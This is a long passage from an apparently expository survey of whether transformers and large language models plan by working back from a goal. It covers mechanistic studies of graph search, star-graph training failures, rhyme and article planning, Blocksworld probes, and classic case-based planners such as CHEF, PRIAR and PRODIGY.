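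A pattern in the attention doesn't prove that the network relies on it, so Brinkmann and colleagues intervened. If the head in layer 4 only supplies the node three steps above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. The researchers ran the network on one tree, replaced a head's output with its output for another such tree, and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

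(*L*ₛ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*ₘ − *L*ᵣ),

where *L* is the prediction error after the swap (*s*), for random guessing (*r*) and for the untouched network (*m*). The result was close to 100% for routes of up to five steps. Anything else the head might have been passing on about the tree made almost no difference.

The search from the goal can cover at most five steps because the first layer only prepares the pairs. For longer routes, the network also searches from other nodes in parallel. It uses the positions of commas and other tokens it no longer needs as scratch space. At each of these positions, it climbs from a different node before the prompt has named the goal. If one position holds the stretch from A through E to B, and the search from the goal has also reached B, the network can join the two at B. When the researchers replaced the contents of these positions with contents from other trees,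 predictions changed little or not at all for routes of up to five steps, but got clearly worse for longer ones.

As a fallback, the network's last two layers also favour any next node that isn't a leaf, since a leaf other than the goal must be a dead end. A network that used only this heuristic would fail whenever both branches continued.

The analysis covers only prompts that list the pairs from the leaves upwards, although the network trained on shuffled lists. The researchers gave each node two tokens, one for when it comes first in a pair and one for when it comes second, which may have made the lookups easier to learn.

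### Other methods with similar scores

A network can also search without starting from the goal. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on graphs of up to 41 nodes, with one-way edges and often several routes. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets. In the example above, node 3 leads to 5 and node 5 leads to 6, so merging their sets shows that 3 leads to 6. A further merge can add everything within two steps of 6. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, whereas Brinkmann's network gains one step per layer. The same merging works in reverse if each position stores the nodes that lead to it.

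The researchers traced which attention operations mattered for 2,000 graphs and found this method in almost all of them. Their procedure didn't find it in an untrained network, so it doesn't detect the method in every network.

Whether a network learned to search depended on its training examples. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually so close that looking one or two steps ahead is enough, and a network trained on these did badly when it had to look further. A network trained on an even mix of distances was almost perfect. When the training examples went up to 12 steps, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but no more. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and making the network bigger didn't help.

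Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, found a method with no step-by-step search. They trained transformers with only two layers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, and reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs. The first layer gives each edge a position in an abstract space, so that edges close together in the graph are close together there too. The second layer attends to the edges at the current node and those at the goal. The network then appears to choose the edge *i* at the current node that minimises

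‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ‖,

the distance to the nearest edge *j* at the goal. It is like walking through a town by always taking the street that points most directly at the church tower, on a map drawn so that this rarely leads to a dead end.

The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Distances between edges in the network closely matched those from a standard mathematical method for laying out graphs (a correlation of 0.92), and a program that followed the same rule with that method's distances scored 99.32%. If this account is right, a network whose internal lists have fewer than 45 numbers shouldn't have room for the layout, because ten nodes can have 45 edges. As predicted, lists of 32 numbers were too short, while lists of 64 were long enough.

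Scores alone could not distinguish these three methods, so researchers had to examine the models' internal computations to tell backward chaining from accurate estimates of distance.

### The star that transformers couldn't solve

At about the same time, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reported in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that transformers failed at what looks like an easier task. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead out from the start and one of them ends at the goal. A network could solve every star by tracing the route back from the goal, but two versions of GPT-2 and a network of another type, Mamba, did no better than picking an arm at random. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), this happened even with two arms of five nodes.

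This happens because, during training, the network sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each next one. Suppose the correct route is 1, 3, 5, 6, 7. When the network learns to predict 5, it can already see the 3, so it only needs to find the pair that begins with 3. It can predict every later node the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first node after the start requires looking ahead, and once the network has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the rest of the route about how to find that node.

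These networks had never learned to choose the first step. This differs from small errors building up over a long plan, where a network usually gets each step right and might recover if something checked its work.

Later work has narrowed their broad conclusion about the limits of next-token prediction. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed several ways to train the same kind of model to solve stars, and attributed the failure to too much supervision. He also argued that stars are hard because they are so minimal that a network can't break the task into easier parts. Brinkmann's random trees are easier because some of their goals are only a step or two from the root. A network can learn to take one step back on those and then repeat it.

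### Discovering a search and carrying it out

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the cheat in *The Depth Ceiling* by asking only for the first node after the start. They trained each model on stars with arms of one fixed length, so it couldn't learn from easier cases first, and they didn't let any model write out its reasoning. The table gives the longest arms, in steps, on which each model did better than chance.

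| Model | How it learned | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-4o managed only two more steps than the transformer with 1.6 million weights, and giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers didn't help at all. GPT-5.4's seven steps are less impressive than they look, because a model only had to clearly beat chance for one number of arms. GPT-5.4 was already making many mistakes at six steps. The study didn't include later models such as Astra, which may get further.

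A model first learned to name any node next to the start, which amounts to guessing among the arms at random. Its accuracy then either jumped to nearly perfect or stayed where it was. It didn't rise gradually because a partial search doesn't improve the answers. A model that traces three steps back along a six-step arm still can't identify the right first node, so training does little to reinforce what it has learned. Luck also seems to play a part, since Qwen3-32B learned five-step stars with four or five arms, but not with two, three or ten.

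Models could carry out longer searches than they could learn from scratch. Every model trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step arms did better than chance on arms of up to eight steps. On these longer arms, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were answers on the right branch but too close to the goal, equivalent to answering 5 instead of 3 in the blocks example. One would expect such errors from a model that works back from the goal and runs out of layers before it reaches the start.

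Xu and colleagues then taught the search explicitly by training models to write the route backwards from the goal. The large models learned this in about 20 training updates and could handle arms of 20 steps, the longest tested. For the small transformer, they then removed the written steps one at a time during training. By the end, it could search six steps back without writing anything, though only on stars with two arms. Its weights could have held a six-step search from the start, but training on answers alone had never produced one longer than three steps. Xu and colleagues find this encouraging for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning traces.

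Small transformers can solve long planning problems when they are taught every step. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained small transformers to carry out one instruction at a time and keep the rest in an external memory, so that each call to the network included only what that instruction needed. The networks solved over 99% of new Blocksworld problems, and a version with a simpler memory solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For Blocksworld, though, the networks learned the all-to-the-table recipe. The researchers had already worked out why that recipe works, and the networks only had to apply it. Brinkmann's network, by contrast, was trained only on trees and correct routes, and it developed backward chaining without being taught the method.

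### Two layers and a written trail

Writing down its steps also lets a network search by trial and error. In depth-first search, it keeps moving to unvisited nodes, and when there are none to move to, it goes back the way it came and tries another branch. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi gave computer-checked proofs that two layers are enough for this. The network needs internal lists whose total size grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes, *N*. With one layer, that size must grow at least in proportion to *N*², because the layer's attention must bring far more information to one position.

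The first layer of the two-layer network copies each token to the position after it, so that every edge, and every move in the written trail, can be read from a single position. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to each unvisited node that the current node leads to, and another gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore backtracks only when the current node leads to no unvisited nodes.

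Plain depth-first search uses the goal only to determine when to stop. Starting from node 1 in the blocks example, it is as likely to pick up A as B, and it would detect a wrong choice after reaching node 8. It doesn't choose moves by means-end inference, though the route left after removing the dead ends does consist of steps that lead to the goal.

More layers let the goal guide the moves. For any *k* of three or more, Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with *k* layers can look

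1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

steps ahead. Before each move, it checks whether any unvisited neighbour can reach the goal within that distance and, if so, goes there. Three layers can look two steps ahead, six layers nine, and ten layers 129. The doubling comes from merging sets of reachable nodes, much as in the networks that Saparov and colleagues took apart. In the blocks example, four layers could see three steps ahead, which isn't enough from node 1, but five layers would see five and pick up B at once.

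The look-ahead theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also assumes that each position can attend to later ones, which chatbots' models generally can't do. The check doesn't guarantee the shortest route either. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find the two-layer search, but they fix the first layer in advance and train the second on carefully chosen search trails. For a network with many more layers, the gap between what it could compute and what it learns may be as wide as it was on the star graphs.

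### The grade these networks reach

Transformers can do backward chaining in their activations, and Brinkmann's network meets grade 1 because it works out means from a represented goal. It copies the goal to where it computes its answer, represents which node leads to which, and combines the two to find its next step. The interventions show that the answer depends on these representations. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's terms, the network uses the linking facts rather than jumping straight from the goal to a familiar first step. However, it meets grade 1 only in a simplified setting, where the prompt gives the result of each action and there are no preconditions to check.

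The set-merging networks also meet grade 1, since forward search counts. The network in *Spectral Journey* is harder to grade. It chooses a step because that step appears to bring the goal closer, but it seems to estimate this from a layout of the graph without working out the rest of the route. A classical planner uses similar estimates, but only to decide where to search first.

None of these networks comes close to grade 2, a fully general procedure. Brinkmann's network has some generality, because it works the same way whichever numbers label the nodes, but it can't read a PDDL file or plan a delivery. It also doesn't meet grade 3, which requires a network to have an end of its own, because its goal comes from the prompt.

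A large language model has enough layers for this kind of search, but it was trained on ordinary text, which rarely presents problems graded by length. It could still have learned short backward searches where looking ahead helps predict the next word, as in rhyming poetry.

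## Do large language models work back from a goal?

A language model writing a rhyming couplet has a reason to look ahead, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the first, and the words before it have to lead there naturally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how the company's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found "rabbit" in Haiku's activations before it began the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

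### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's computation using 30 million "features". Only a few are active on any given text, and each tends to respond to one recognisable concept. At the line break after "grab it", features for the rhyming sound activated features for two words that could end the next line, "rabbit" and "habit".

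The second network only imitates Haiku, so the researchers tested this by changing the activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the line tended to end in "habit", and the words before it changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" in the original line had depended on the planned ending, because the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons. Altering features at other positions did not change the ending.

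The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for instance, Haiku wrote about a green meadow instead of a peaceful night. A model that improvised would have written the original line and then forced "green" onto the end.

The 70% figure measures how reliably Haiku follows a plan someone else inserts, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed the features in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their case studies from the successes.

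### Why reading the plan is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the Haiku findings into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the very next token.
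- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so only the first condition holds.

Earlier studies often trained a probe to predict a model's later words from its activations and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the next several numbers when a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting needs no plan.

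The researchers used stories to show that a model may not rely on what a probe finds. Models read an opening sentence and had to add one that introduced an animal. A probe reading Llama-3 8B's activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which of four animals the model would choose. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the story switched to the new animal less than 10% of the time. There was also little in the stories that prepared for the animal. One had a "small, curious fox", but many other animals can be small and curious.

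### "An accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a simpler case of looking ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose the article before it names the job. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description activated features for "accountant", which activated features that favour "an".

The researchers intervened in several ways:

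- Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely.
- Multiplying them by five in sentences the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.
- Multiplying them while holding all other features fixed had a much weaker effect. So "accountant" doesn't simply resemble "an" inside the model, but works largely through the features for choosing an article.

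These changes barely affected sentences that needed "a", the more common article and the models' default. The smallest models always wrote "a".

The model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with another task, in which some animals leave and the model has to complete "Now, there". If one dog remains, the model should write "is" before "1", and it is hard to see "is 1 dog left" as a stored unit. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb. In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and intervening on them had little effect. The ability seems to develop separately for each task.

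### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Later studies of rhyme seem to contradict one another, partly because they intervened at different places and measured different things.

| Study | Models | Where changing activations changed the rhyme | Did earlier words prepare for the new rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | End of the first line, in the larger models | Little sign of it |
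| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Last word of the first line; clearly at the line break in only two model sizes | Yes, to some extent |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Last word of the first line in most models; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | The token just before the rhyme | Not measured |

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models mostly improvised when writing rhyming couplets. Only near the end of the second line did the models use the sound that ended the first line to find a rhyming word. When the researchers changed the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The middle of the second line changed too, but the new words led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The exceptions were over short distances. For example, a feature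 for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite, that such planning is universal, even in models with one billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations on a new poem. For example, Gemma2 9B first wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

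To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the line again. Given "bathed in a golden", for example, a model may well write "light" even without the first line to rhyme with. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Pushing the models towards a different answer to a question also changed whether they wrote "a" or "an".

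Both teams require forward and backward planning, so their definitions explain little of the disagreement, but their tests differ more. Maar and colleagues test whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen keep pushing the model towards a new rhyme and test whether the new words lead to it better than the original words would. The push might hide a small benefit from the new words. Maar and colleagues' test could pick up a shared topic instead of planning. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about the moon, which is likely to end in "light" even if the model never plans a rhyme.

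A change in rhyme after altering the last word's activations is also weak evidence of a plan. A model that improvised would still produce a different rhyme, because the altered word would give it a different sound to match. The line break is a better place to intervene because it has no sound of its own. If changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored something about the rhyme at that point.

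In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran a model on a line ending in "fear" and copied some of its activations into a run where the line ended in "fright". When the copy worked, the model's next line rhymed with "fear" instead, as in "and hoped that someone would appear". In the largest model of each of the three families they tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But replacing those activations in every layer changed the rhyme in 67% of attempts with Gemma-3-27B and in no more than 7% with any other model.

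In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads move most of the rhyme information from the last word of a line to the line break, around layer 30. The other models keep attending to the last word itself. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, but steering with averaged activations showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Like Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues found that the line break clearly mattered in Gemma3 27B. The only other model in which they found this was Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In both models, changing the line break affected the earlier words almost as much as changing the last word did, so these are the best parallels to Haiku among open models. The other models choose rhymes that fit, but it is doubtful that they prepare for them more than a few words ahead.

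*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first presented results from two small models as a replication of the Haiku finding. In one prompt, Gemma 2 2B had to supply the last word of a four-line verse. Inserting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to 46%, but only when the feature was inserted at the final token of the prompt, just before the answer. A July 2026 correction adds that changing the line break has no effect in these models.

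Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer in an early layer, attention heads pass the answer on, and no later layer corrects it. Factual recall shows the same pattern, through mostly different heads. This can all happen while the model produces a single token, so prolepsis is better evidence that the model makes a firm choice than that it works back from a later goal.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models rarely prepare for a later word partly because of the problem that hindered the star-graph networks. During pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake has little effect on its later predictions. Reinforcement learning may encourage more planning, because a model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

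### What Blocksworld-trained models represent

A couplet has no preconditions to satisfy and no state to track. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for representations of both in models that write real plans. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, using three kinds of training plan: random sequences of legal moves, whose final state became the goal; random sequences that never returned to an earlier state; and plans from the classical planner Fast Downward.

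| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Every legal next action ranked above every illegal one | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves, no repeated states | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The third column compares the probabilities each model gave to possible next actions. The model trained on Fast Downward's plans did worst on this measure but best at reaching goals in larger problems. In the three-block puzzle, picking up B first is legal but doesn't help to build the tower. Efficient plans leave out that move, so training only on them wouldn't teach a model to rank it above an illegal one. The model trained on random moves usually wrote legal plans for six blocks, but none of them reached the goal.

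From the middle layers onwards, probes classified actions as legal or illegal almost perfectly, even for models that ranked actions badly. They also detected whether the hand was empty. They were much worse at detecting facts like "C is on A", which a planner needs to work out what to unstack. The models might store such facts in a form that these simple probes can't read.

The probes read the activations after the researchers had added a possible action to the text. The probes show that the models can recognise a legal action once it is written, but not that they use this information to choose one. The probes still worked on problems with six to ten blocks, where the models mostly failed to reach the goal. Emami and colleagues say they haven't shown that any of these representations help produce the plans.

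### Looking for goals in reasoning models

Reasoning models present the same difficulty. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes collected useless keys in mazes. On average, the probes placed the goal within two squares of its true position. They predicted the model's first move correctly 41.5% of the time before it wrote its reasoning trace and 66.5% afterwards. Before the trace, they predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

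The researchers then copied in activations from a maze where the goal or the model's own position was different. Copying one layer at a time had no effect. The model's move changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the prompt described the maze or just before the model gave its move. Replacing the activations at the maze description is much like giving the model a different maze, and replacing them just before the move may only copy a decision the model had already made in the other maze. Neither result identifies a goal that the model uses to work out its moves. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of language-model agents, takes its title from a similar gap between what a model represents and what it uses.

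Some parts of planning have better causal evidence. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared maths problems that differed by one operation. Copying activations between them changed how ready the model was to give its final answer, so the model had represented which operations it needed. Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted activations into QwQ-32B in a setting closer to classical planning, but those activations concern what the actions do, not what the goal requires.

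*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reads subgoals from a model's activations, changes those subgoals, and has another model judge whether the resulting text fits the intended subgoal. This can show that a subgoal guides what the model writes, but it would take a further test to show that the model derived the subgoal from a larger goal.

### Is a rhyme a goal or a constraint?

Haiku may have chosen "like a starving" because it fits with "rabbit", rather than as a means of reaching it. Someone filling in a crossword similarly chooses a word that fits the letters already there, but the word isn't a means of achieving those letters. Haiku could have written "rabbit" at once, whereas the hand in Blocksworld can't pick up A until C is out of the way.

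Ordinary prediction could also explain the choice. If a model expects "accountant" with 70% probability and "bookkeeper" with 30%, it should give "an" a probability of 70%, whether or not it is aiming at either word. Similarly, once a model expects a line to end in "rabbit", the probability of each possible earlier word follows

P(word | ending) ∝ P(word) × P(ending | word).

The word "like" becomes more probable because "rabbit" is more likely to follow it. A good means also makes its end more likely, so the formula describes means-end reasoning equally well. When a system writes one token at a time, each word is also an action that changes what it will write next.

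The rhyme experiments therefore support part of grade 1, the minimum for means-end inference, by showing that a represented ending can shape the words before it. They don't show that Haiku worked out what each word would make possible, since it may have learned directly that comparisons often precede animals. They also show only one step back from the goal. Nobody has shown that "like" gave Haiku a further goal to work back from, as "A must be clear" does in the blocks puzzle.

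### A test for a real plan

A test based on the three-block puzzle would distinguish between these possibilities. In a second version of the rules, the hand can also slide a block out from under a pile, so that the rest of the pile drops onto the table. The accompanying table lists the first action of the shortest plan for three goals.

| Goal | Usual rules | Sliding allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A on B and B on C | Unstack C | Pick up B |
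| C on B | Unstack C | Unstack C |
| B on C | Pick up B | Pick up B |

If the hand can slide blocks, it can build the tower in four actions by stacking B on C, sliding A out from underneath them and placing A on top.

An experimenter would first find the activations that carry the goal and those that carry the rules, then copy each set from one run to another without changing the prompt. Replacing the tower goal with "B on C" should change the first action to picking up B. Replacing the usual rules with the sliding rules should make the same change when the goal is the tower, but no change when the goal is C on B. Neither a simple link between a goal and its usual first move nor a link between a rule and a move would produce this pattern. The experimenter would also need larger, newly generated problems, because a model could have memorised all six cases in the table.

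To test whether a model chains backward, an experimenter would have to change one of its subgoals. If it does, then after "A must be clear" is erased, the model should no longer unstack C for that reason, but it should still stack B on C if that is still possible. Inserting "B must be clear" in a problem where D is on B should make the model unstack D.

With a reasoning model, the experimenter would have to make these changes before the model wrote the subgoal in its trace, or edit the trace as well. Otherwise the model could copy the old subgoal from it. QwQ-32B would be a reasonable model to start with. Its weights are public, and it solved 96% of Kharlapenko and colleagues' ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, so there would be plenty of correct plans to disrupt.

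## Is adapting a remembered plan means-end reasoning?

The experiment on QwQ-32B might find a mixture of recall and inference. The model could recall the usual six steps for the tower and then add a step to uncover B, because D is on it. Most tests of language models treat recall and inference as competing explanations, but programmers were already combining them in the 1980s, in what they called case-based planning. A case is an old problem stored with its plan. Given a new problem, the program retrieves a similar case and changes the old plan to fit. Anyone can read the code of such a program and see which steps it retrieved and which it worked out.

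### Three programs that plan from memory

Kristian Hammond's CHEF created Szechwan recipes by altering old ones. It filed each recipe under the goals the recipe achieved and the problems it avoided, and searched for an old recipe that matched on both. It then altered that recipe using rules written for cooking. Muñoz-Avila and Cox, in *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, give the example of a rule that raspberries can replace strawberries, which turns a strawberry soufflé recipe into a raspberry soufflé recipe. CHEF tested the new recipe in a simulator. If the dish failed, CHEF repaired the recipe and stored both the failure and the repair, so that it could predict the same problem next time.

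CHEF kept no record of what each step in a plan was for. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, object that its rules could therefore produce plans that were wrong even by the program's own knowledge of cooking. Kambhampati later tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Blocksworld, and he makes a similar complaint about language models.

PRIAR, the program that Kambhampati and Hendler wrote, does keep such a record. For every condition in a plan, it stores a link

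(*E*, *s*, *C*, *d*),

which means that effect *E* of step *s* satisfies condition *C* of step *d*. The starting facts count as effects of an initial step, and the goals as conditions of a final one. In a new problem, a condition may have no link, a link may fail because its fact is no longer true, or a link may no longer lead to any goal. PRIAR picks the old plan, and decides which new block should stand in for which old one, by looking for the fewest and least serious faults of this kind. It then deletes steps that no longer serve a goal, adds a task of the form "achieve *C*" for each condition that has lost its support, and passes these tasks to an ordinary planner. In about 80 sets of Blocksworld trials, this took 79% less time on average than planning from scratch.

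A third approach stores the reasoning as well as the plan. In *Derivational Analogy*, Carbonell (1985) proposed that a program could recreate an old line of reasoning, including the reason for each decision. In *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, Veloso and Carbonell (1993) added this to a planner that works by backward chaining. At each choice, the planner records what it chose, what it rejected and why. In one of their examples, a rocket that can make a single one-way trip has to deliver two objects. Delivering either object first strands the other, so the planner has to load both before it moves the rocket.

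The program retrieves a past case that partly matches the new problem. It starts with a simple measure of similarity, which the researchers wanted it to refine as it learned which cases had helped. It then repeats the old decisions as long as the reasons for them still hold, and plans from scratch where they don't. Muñoz-Avila and Cox describe a search that considered boarding a plane at a subway station and rejected the idea. To reuse that decision in a new problem, the planner only has to check whether there is a plane at the station.

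The programs also differed in what information they had besides their memories. CHEF relied on its recipes for information about cooking. PRIAR and PRODIGY had a full list of actions with their preconditions and effects, so they could have planned without memories.

### A fourth block in the way

Suppose a program like PRIAR has stored the six-step plan for the tower. The new problem is the same except that a fourth block, D, is on top of B. (PRIAR's own actions move a block in one go, but the method is the same.)

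| Stored step | What it needs, and where that came from |
|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear and hand is empty (start) |
| 2. Put down C | hand holds C (step 1) |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table and B is clear (start); hand is empty (step 2) |
| 4. Stack B on C | hand holds B (step 3); C is clear (step 2) |
| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table (start); A is clear (step 1); hand is empty (step 4) |
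| 6. Stack A on B | hand holds A (step 5); B is clear (step 4) |

D breaks only one link: step 3 relied on B being clear at the start. Step 6 also needs B to be clear, but step 4 clears it. The program therefore adds the task of clearing B before step 3.

The planner now has to find a means to an end. B must be clear, and unstacking D from B clears it, but this leaves D in the hand, which must be empty for step 3. If D is unstacked just after step 2, the hand can put it in three places. Putting D on A would interfere with step 5, and putting it on C would interfere with step 4. Putting it on the table breaks no links. PRIAR chooses the option that disturbs the old plan least, so D goes on the table, and the new plan has eight steps. No shorter plan exists, because all four blocks have to move.

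A verifier such as VAL, which can't plan, could notice that B isn't clear. Choosing to unstack D requires more, because the program adds that step for what it will make true. The other six steps come from memory, but the program keeps each one only while its effects still lead to a goal. If the goal no longer included A on B, the program would delete steps 5 and 6.

This doesn't always produce a sensible plan. Kambhampati and Hendler imagine a plan for catching a flight and reading a newspaper, in which the traveller buys the newspaper at the airport. If the traveller no longer has to fly, PRIAR keeps the trip to the airport, because the traveller can still buy a newspaper there. A planner that started from the new goal would look for a nearer shop.

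A program with a memory like CHEF's could produce the same eight steps without representing what unstacking does, by following a rule such as "if something is on the block you need, put it on the table first". As with an unaltered plan, we can't tell from the repaired steps alone how the planner arrived at them.

### How hard is it to modify a plan?

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, prove that modifying an old plan can, in the worst case, be as hard as planning from scratch, even when the new problem differs from the old one by a single goal fact. We therefore can't call adapting a plan a lesser achievement than making one on the grounds that it is always easier.

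They argue that modifying a plan can't always be easy, because a short series of modifications can solve any planning problem, and planning in general is hard. A planner can start with an empty plan, which solves a problem that has no goals, then add one goal fact at a time, modifying the plan to achieve each one, until all the goals are included. For the tower, this takes two modifications, one for B on C and one for A on B.

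Modifying a plan can even be harder than making a new one if the planner must keep as many of the old steps as possible. Nebel and Koehler describe a class of problems that can be solved from scratch in polynomial time but become NP-complete under this restriction, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them. Muñoz-Avila and Cox reply that many programs don't impose the restriction. Replaying old decisions is no harder in the worst case than planning from scratch, and it was faster on average in every experiment they knew of. In Nebel and Koehler's own tests of two other programs, reuse saved time in some cases, but in others modifying the old plan took more than five times as long as planning from scratch.

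Finding the right plan to modify can also be hard. In Blocksworld, any block in the remembered plan could stand for any block in the new problem, so with eight blocks there are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair them up. One of the programs that Nebel and Koehler tested tries every pairing. Finding the best match can even be harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler prove that it is NP-hard even in Blocksworld when the goal has several towers, although finding some plan that works is easy there.

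The claim that a language model solves hard new problems by adapting plans it has seen is therefore incomplete, because adapting them may be as hard as planning from scratch. This is only a limited problem for the approximate retrieval thesis, since the proof concerns worst cases and a model may meet mostly easy ones. Blocksworld is a poor place to look for hard cases, because the all-to-the-table recipe solves every solvable problem with little computation. Even when adapting a plan is hard, it need not involve means-end reasoning. A program could alter an old plan at random and run each version through a verifier until one passed, without choosing any step for its effects.

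### Four ways to reuse a plan

"Adapting a remembered plan" covers several procedures, which three changes to the tower problem can tell apart.

| Kind of reuse | Blocks have new names | D is on B | D is on a spare block, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Names the wrong blocks | Fails at step 3 | Works |
| Filling slots in a template | Works | Fails at step 3 | Works |
| Applying the all-to-the-table recipe | Works | Works | Works, but moves D for no reason |
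| Repair guided by preconditions | Works | Works | Works, and leaves D alone |

Neither verbatim recall nor slot-filling reaches any grade of means-end inference, though slot-filling can be completely reliable. Nebel and Koehler point out that if all the starting facts and goals match once the new names replace the old ones, the renamed plan is certain to work. The goal helps determine which block goes in which slot, but the program doesn't need any information about what the actions do.

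A recipe is harder to classify. The early planner STRIPS could store a sequence of steps and reuse it as a single action. A planner could treat the all-to-the-table recipe the same way, representing what it needs (room on the table) and what it achieves (any tower). If the planner picks the recipe because of what it achieves, it reaches grade 1 in choosing the recipe, like the person who picks up scissors because they open parcels. It doesn't reach grade 1 in choosing each step, which is why it moves D off E. A planner that runs the recipe without representing what the recipe needs doesn't reach grade 1 even in choosing it, and will get stuck on a crowded table.

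Repair guided by preconditions reaches grade 1, both in the steps it adds and in the old steps it keeps because they still lead to the goal. It reaches grade 2, full generality, if it works the same way in every domain. PRIAR comes close, since it uses the same procedure for stacking blocks and for planning how to machine metal parts. A language model might repair plans only in domains it knows well, which would leave it at grade 1.

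Recovering from a setback isn't enough to show that a planner has reached grade 3, in which it has an end of its own. Kambhampati and Hendler recall a film about Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms by following plans from STRIPS. In the film, Charley Rosen, the laboratory's founder, moves the boxes, and the robot's software works out how to recover and completes the plan. This persistence is impressive, but it gives us no reason to think that Shakey cared where the boxes went.

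Some evidence is consistent with language models repairing remembered plans. GPT-4 could often fix a Blocksworld plan once it knew which action had failed, and Gemini 3 Pro did not move irrelevant blocks. Neither result shows that the model began with a remembered plan.

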